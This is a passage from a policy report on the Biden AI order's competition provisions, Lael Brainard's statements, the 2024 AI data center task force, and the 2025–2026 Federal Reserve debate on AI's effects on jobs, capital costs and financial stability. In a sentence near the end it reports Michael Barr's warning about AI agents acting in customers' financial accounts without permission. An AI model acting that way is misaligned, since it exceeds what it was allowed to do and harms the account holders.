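Section 5.3 directed the head of every agency developing AI policy to use existing powers to promote competition. They were to address the risks of "concentrated control of key inputs," stop unlawful collusion and keep dominant firms from disadvantaging their rivals. Section 2 of the order identifies these inputs as semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data. A new company that wants to train a frontier model needs large amounts of most of these, and may have to buy them from a competitor.

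The duty had no deadline and left agencies to decide what was appropriate. Because the Federal Trade Commission is an independent agency, the order only encouraged it to consider using its powers, including its power to write rules.

On January 25, 2024, the Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about them. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, counted the inquiry as progress on section 5.3 but noted that the Commission did not explicitly mention the order. The Commission may well have acted without Biden's encouragement, since it already had the legal power to demand the information.

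The Commission's staff published their findings on January 17, 2025, three days before Brainard left office. They examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained rights such as shares in their partners' equity or revenue, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain. The deals could also make it costly for a developer to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud company access to sensitive information about a potential rival. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

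The rest of section 5.3 tried to help small firms directly. The secretary of commerce was to use the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research, to open the industry to more companies. The measures included:

- membership rules for the new National Semiconductor Technology Center that would attract startups;
- mentorship programs;
- better access for small firms to equipment, data, training and chip designs;
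- possible terms in research funding that would give small firms access to facilities.

Stanford HAI had recorded no progress on any of these measures when it last updated its tracker in June 2024. The measures had no deadline and the White House had not reported on them either, so the Commerce Department may have done work on them that went unreported.

The order directed the Small Business Administration to prioritize AI in awarding up to $2 million in prizes to accelerators, programs that help young companies grow. In January 2024 the agency listed AI as a focus of its prize competition but did not specify how much money would go to it. Even the full $2 million could hardly affect competition in frontier models, given that Amazon had agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The prizes were better suited to helping small businesses use AI or build products with it. The order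 also directed the agency to check whether its loan programs covered the cost of adopting AI. Such loans could have reached many more firms.

### Brainard's position on large technology firms

In September 2024, Brainard discussed competition in technology during a Council on Foreign Relations conversation, *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lael Brainard*. An investor asked how she reconciled the aim of leading in AI with attempts to break up technology companies that had invested billions of dollars.

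Brainard declined to discuss particular cases, saying that she did not get involved in them. She acknowledged that the scale of data and computing power was "quite daunting" and that certain companies had achieved it. These companies may also benefit from network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. But she wanted newcomers with new ideas to be able to gain customers and not be "locked out" by those advantages. She called this a complicated balancing act and left it to the competition authorities to decide where to draw the line.

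Her answer fits section 5.3, which also treats control of data and computing power as a possible barrier to new firms, but it is less specific. She did not propose a test for when scale becomes a problem or say whether a cloud company should be able to invest in an AI developer that depends on it. Her caution is understandable, because a White House official who commented on a pending case could give the defendant grounds to call the case political.

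Earlier in the event, she had made a broader case for competition policy. She said that the US economy had become more concentrated over several decades, that small businesses had trouble entering markets with a few dominant players, and that corporate profits were at a historically high share. She argued that competition makes it harder for companies to keep prices high when their costs fall. She cited junk fees, rather than AI, as an example of what the administration had done.

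Brainard's clearest action on AI competition as chair of the White House Competition Council was convening a meeting in January 2024, the same month the Commission opened its inquiry. The timing suggests a shared concern but does not show that she prompted the inquiry.

The administration's most concrete step on algorithmic pricing was the lawsuit that the Justice Department and eight states filed in August 2024 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords were using the software to share private data and align their prices. That December the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. Competition policy could do more about algorithmic pricing than about frontier AI, because the department could enforce an existing antitrust law and identify the people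 paying higher prices.

### What survived in 2025 and 2026

Trump's revocation of the order did not change the duties explained in the wage guidance, because those duties come from statutes. The principles were never legally binding, but employers can no longer assume that the federal government supports them. The Department of Labor keeps its October 2024 announcement online under a general notice that some of its news releases may not reflect current policy. That notice does not show that the department formally withdrew the principles.

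The guide for contractors lost most of its basis in January 2025, when Trump rescinded Executive Order 11246 and ordered the Labor Department to stop investigating and enforcing claims under it. Order 11246 had covered about one-fifth of US workers, according to *Worker Policy Watch*, a tracker run by the workers' rights group NELP. Contractors must still obey the Civil Rights Act, like other employers, but the Labor Department, which wrote the guide, no longer checks whether they follow the guide's main provisions.

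On competition, the Commission's staff report remains public, but Trump's July 2025 AI action plan called for a review of the Commission's Biden-era investigations to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The case against RealPage continued, and in November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would restrict the company's use of landlords' private data.

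The new Trump administration's plan also called for "rapid retraining" of people who lose their jobs to AI, with the Labor Department paying for it from discretionary funds, HR Dive reported. The department has also committed to a research program that will combine public and private data on AI adoption, productivity and the demand for jobs and skills, according to its *AI Workforce Hub*. This could fill a gap that Bernstein's economists had identified, the lack of comprehensive records of how individual workers move between occupations over several years.

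### Whether the order could have done more

One objection to the provisions on workers and competition is that they mostly produced reports and guidance. Section 6 gave displaced workers no new benefits, and section 5.3 did not require any large company to share computing power or data. The usual reply is that an executive order cannot create new law or spending. Biden would have needed Congress to expand unemployment insurance or rewrite antitrust law.

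The reply is right about benefits and antitrust law, but Biden could still have required the Labor Department to publish its report on displaced workers. He could also have made more use of the government's power as a customer by trying to add conditions on AI in hiring, such as independent audits, to federal contracts. Johnson's 1965 order had bound contractors this way for six decades. Contractors might have challenged the new conditions in court, and Trump could have removed them as easily as he rescinded Johnson's order. But while they lasted, they would have bound employers, which the voluntary principles never did.

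## Brainard's statements on AI's economic effects and the 2024 data center task force

In September 2024 the White House assigned Brainard's National Economic Council (NEC) to co-lead a task force on AI data centers, the facilities that house the chips for training and running AI models. This was the clearest AI task that the White House publicly gave the NEC. The White House announced the task force after a September 12 roundtable where officials and executives discussed the power, permits and workers that data centers need.

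The White House listed twelve participants from industry, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and senior executives of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Others came from the data center companies CoreWeave and Quality Technology Services, the power companies AES and Exelon, and a research institute for the electricity industry. Four of the eighteen officials listed worked at the NEC: Brainard, her deputy Navtej Dhillon, and two advisers, one of whom specialized in energy and climate.

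The NEC was to lead the task force with the National Security Council and the office of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The task force would coordinate federal policy so that data center projects advanced in line with economic, security and environmental goals. It would work with agencies to get them enough resources and name a single contact for developers in each agency. It would also identify where existing law let agencies help and where Congress would have to act.

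The White House announced several other measures:

- The Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of large infrastructure projects, would set timelines with developers and fund agencies that sped up reviews of clean energy projects for data centers.
- The Energy Department would create a team to guide data center owners to its loans, grants, tax credits and technical help.
- The Energy Department would also keep sharing information on how to reuse closed coal plants, which already have electrical equipment.
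- The Army Corps of Engineers would identify existing general permits that could spare some data centers a slower individual review.

In return, the companies agreed only to continue the dialogue, and the largest cloud companies reaffirmed earlier commitments to reach net zero carbon emissions and buy clean energy.

### The January 2025 infrastructure order

The task force had four months before the administration ended and does not appear to have published any findings, so its influence on later policy is hard to trace. On January 14, 2025, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which dealt with many of the same problems. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land that private companies could lease for AI data centers. Developers would pay for construction and had to add enough clean power to match what their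 data centers used. The sites were meant to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Biden left office six days later, before the February 28 deadline for finding the sites, so the order depended on Trump. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day but initially left this one in place. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four in July. On July 23, Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order and issued his own, which still offered federal land and faster permits but dropped the clean power requirement, the main environmental condition. It supported gas, coal and nuclear plants for data centers instead.

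### The objection from public-interest groups

On October 4, 2024, 35 organizations wrote to Biden, Zients and Brainard to object to the roundtable. The organizations included the National Consumer Law Center (2024), Public Citizen, the Open Markets Institute and a group of Amazon employees concerned about the climate. They complained that the White House had heard from technology and energy companies but not from climate, labor or consumer advocates.

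The published list supports them, since it names no union, consumer group or environmental organization. Two of the officials, John Podesta and Ali Zaidi, worked on climate policy, but nobody on the list represented workers or households. This gap mattered because the White House reported that participants had discussed jobs for pipefitters and electricians and ways to keep consumers' energy costs low.

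The groups also argued that data centers were keeping coal plants open and would probably raise electricity bills. They wrote that the cost of state tax breaks for data centers had at least doubled in some states and risen more than tenfold in others, and that the lost revenue was hurting public schools.

The groups also objected on competition grounds, which were also Brainard's responsibility as chair of the White House Competition Council. The administration was suing Alphabet, Amazon and Meta under antitrust law, and the groups thought that asking these companies for advice undermined the cases. This objection is less convincing, because officials can hardly plan for data centers without talking to the companies that build them, and a meeting does not change the evidence in court. The groups' concern about exclusive power deals is stronger. If the largest companies secure scarce electricity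 first, smaller rivals may have to wait years for it, and faster permits could extend that lead.

The White House does not appear to have replied publicly. Biden's January order addressed some of the complaints by setting labor standards and trying to keep the cost of the new power off other customers' bills, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted these measures.

### Brainard's case for AI in September 2024

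Brainard gave her view of AI's economic effects that same month, at the Council on Foreign Relations event where she also discussed competition. The interviewer, the investment banker Blair Effron, mentioned estimates that AI could be worth $4 trillion to the economy over ten years and asked what explained such optimism. Brainard neither endorsed nor disputed the figure. If it refers to the United States alone, it amounts to $400 billion a year, or only about 1.4 percent of the country's output in 2024.

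She replied that diffusion was "at its most nascent stages" and that most of the changes lay ahead. She expected breakthroughs in health care, better systems for detecting financial fraud, and important uses in national security. She considered US leadership in AI important for competitiveness, security and "safeguarding democracy." To keep it, she said, the government had to work with companies on infrastructure, especially the clean energy and transmission lines that data centers would need.

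Later in the conversation, she gave public investment some of the credit for the US position. She did not think the country would be well placed to maintain its lead in AI without federal support for semiconductor plants, clean energy and fiber networks. She also noted that places with a history of energy production often already have transmission lines, which is the reason for reusing closed coal plants.

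Brainard did not mention job losses in her answer on AI, although the Council of Economic Advisers had published its estimate of vulnerable workers two months earlier. This is weak evidence of what she thought, because Effron had asked about the reasons for optimism. When an audience member asked about training for manufacturing, she talked about apprenticeships and community colleges.

### The December 2025 speech

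After leaving office, Brainard spoke again about AI's economic effects, with jobs as a central topic. In *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* (Brainard, 2025), a December 3 speech to a symposium for central bankers, she argued that AI could raise productivity growth for a decade or more. She said that diffusion was still in its early stages, but that the promise of AI was already changing where capital went and how growth affected employment, a pattern she called capital-based unbalanced growth.

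In the economist William Baumol's 1967 model of unbalanced growth, some sectors become more productive much faster than others, and the rising wages they can afford push up labor costs everywhere. Brainard instead describes the leading sector pushing up the cost of capital.

Brainard expected AI companies' demand for capital to raise financing costs for other businesses, which economists call crowding out, and to affect capital-intensive industries such as manufacturing most. Suppose a manufacturer could build a $100 million plant that would earn $7 million a year. At an interest rate of 6 percent, financing costs $6 million a year and the plant is worth building. If demand from AI companies pushes the rate to 8 percent, financing costs $8 million and the manufacturer drops the plan. The higher rate would hardly affect an accounting firm that owns little besides computers.

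Her explanation of "jobless growth" has two parts. The leading AI companies do not add workers in proportion to their growth, and other companies postpone hiring because they are unsure how AI will affect them. An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine:

| | Share of output | Share of jobs | Growth in output | Growth in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sector | 10% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
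| Everything else | 90% | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 0.04% |

The AI sector contributes 2 of the 2.9 percentage points of growth in output. In an economy with 160 million jobs, employment would rise by only 64,000 in a year.

Most of the weakness in hiring comes from outside the AI sector. If the AI sector hired as fast as it grew, total employment would rise only 0.4 percent, compared with about 1 percent if every other business hired 1 percent more workers. The explanation therefore depends heavily on why ordinary companies are not hiring. Brainard attributes this to uncertainty about AI, which is hard to measure. According to the summary in Georgetown University's *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* (2025), she also discussed tariffs, geopolitical tensions and lingering disruption from the pandemic, any of which could make a company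 delay hiring.

Brainard also warned about how investors were financing AI, with annual investment potentially reaching $1 trillion. She saw stretched share prices, hidden debt, institutions exposed to one another's losses, and liquidity mismatches. A liquidity mismatch arises when, for example, a fund lets investors withdraw quickly but has lent their money to data centers for many years.

For workers and industries that AI does not help, she favored tax policy, training and targeted support over interest rates. Her later analysis is in some tension with her work in office. The task force was meant to speed up data center construction, which, if that analysis is right, makes capital more expensive for the factories that the Biden administration was also subsidizing. Public support for both could still have been worthwhile, but it would have had to offset some of the AI boom's effect on the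 cost of capital.

### The evidence on jobs

When Brainard spoke, the figures fit her description. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and payrolls shrank by about 22,000 jobs a month in the fourth quarter. But the two figures are for different quarters, and many of the lost jobs had been held by federal employees who accepted the Trump administration's offer to resign.

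Unemployment still stayed fairly low. Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook put it at 4.3 percent in a May 2026 speech, a level the Federal Reserve text describes as near the natural rate, the rate consistent with stable inflation. If employers had stopped hiring while the number of people looking for work kept growing, unemployment should have risen well above that level. Weak hiring and low unemployment together suggest that the supply of workers was also growing slowly, probably because of lower immigration and an aging population. Brainard's explanation may be right about some employers, but it cannot by itself account for unemployment staying low while hiring was weak.

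Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct effects in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. The effects on productivity also appeared small, and the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predated generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it may miss the effects of more recent models.

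These findings make it harder to blame AI for the general weakness in hiring. They do not refute Brainard, since she says growth can be jobless before AI replaces many workers, and they match her view that AI's diffusion was at an early stage.

Federal Reserve officials have differed on how worried to be about AI's effect on jobs. In *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Governor Michael Barr (2026) said in February that the labor market had slowed through the previous summer but was stabilizing. Fortune (2026) reported that one of his three scenarios was a "jobless boom." Barr treated this as a possibility, whereas Brainard had used a similar phrase for something already happening.

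Cook was closer to Brainard on policy. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), Cook noted that demand for coders was falling even though overall unemployment was low and growth strong. She warned that the central bank might be unable to counter job losses from AI. Lower interest rates help when companies lack customers, but if AI has taken over part of the work, more spending may raise prices without bringing the same jobs back. Governor Christopher Waller considered the fears overstated. Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) quotes him telling an audience that AI is "not going to replace us as human beings."

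These officials may not represent the whole central bank. Yardeni Research (2026), a market research firm, found in March 2026 that five of the officials voting on interest rates that year had not discussed AI publicly during the period it reviewed.

### The evidence on crowding out

There is good evidence that data centers are raising some prices for everyone else. In May 2026 Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that demand from AI had been pushing up prices for two years. Memory chips cost substantially more, which was raising the price of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues also found higher prices in the industries that supply data centers directly.

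Brainard's speech described a different kind of crowding out. A manufacturer that pays more for chips is competing with AI companies for equipment, but Brainard argued that it also has to pay more for financing. Her claim is difficult to test because government deficits, inflation and central bank policy also affect interest rates. A good test would examine whether companies that depend on outside financing have cut investment more than similar companies that can fund it from their own profits.

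AI may also raise financing costs indirectly. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Jefferson warned that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). If the Fed keeps interest rates higher in response, manufacturers and home buyers pay more to borrow, even if they never compete with an AI company for a loan. Large productivity gains could eventually ease the pressure on prices, but Jefferson considered their timing and size uncertain.

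There is also some doubt about how much AI investment adds to US growth. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* notes that much of the spending may go to imported equipment, which does not count toward US output. It estimates that AI investment and extra spending by people whose shares have risen together add more than one percentage point to growth. Part of that growth would then depend on shareholders' confidence, which can disappear quickly.

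### Borrowing and share prices

Brainard's warnings about finance have held up best. Philip Jefferson (2025) had also taken up the subject in *AI, the economy, and financial stability* twelve days before her speech. A year later, on November 10, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke about the risks of complex AI financing. Borrowing linked to AI was on course to exceed $800 billion that year, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

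Barr's figures are more relevant to the hidden debt that Brainard described. In a speech on November 16, he said AI companies had more than $3 trillion in obligations outside their balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). These obligations had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt. Barr warned that they could magnify losses if investments lost value, and that complex financing could make it hard to tell who would bear those losses.

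In a Federal Reserve survey from the same month, 87 percent of contacts cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The figure measures concern, which can be mistaken, and it combines worries about cyberattacks, AI financing and a possible fall in share prices. Barr also warned about the use of AI in finance, such as trading models that all react the same way and AI agents that act in customers' accounts without permission.

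Bowman also warned that disappointing returns from AI could cause a large correction in share prices. The Economic Policy Institute goes further than Brainard and calls the boom in AI shares a bubble. In February 2026 a report on AI's economic risks by Citrini Research, a little-known firm, unsettled the stock market, according to Bloomberg. That fits Brainard's view that valuations were stretched but does not prove it, since share prices can swing sharply without being too high.

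A fall in share prices does not by itself cause a financial crisis, but it is more dangerous when companies have borrowed against expected profits that they then fail to make and lenders cannot tell which of them is exposed. The Economic Policy Institute expects that a collapse in share prices would also end much of the data center spending. Manufacturers might then raise capital more cheaply, but they would be selling to households that had just lost part of their savings.
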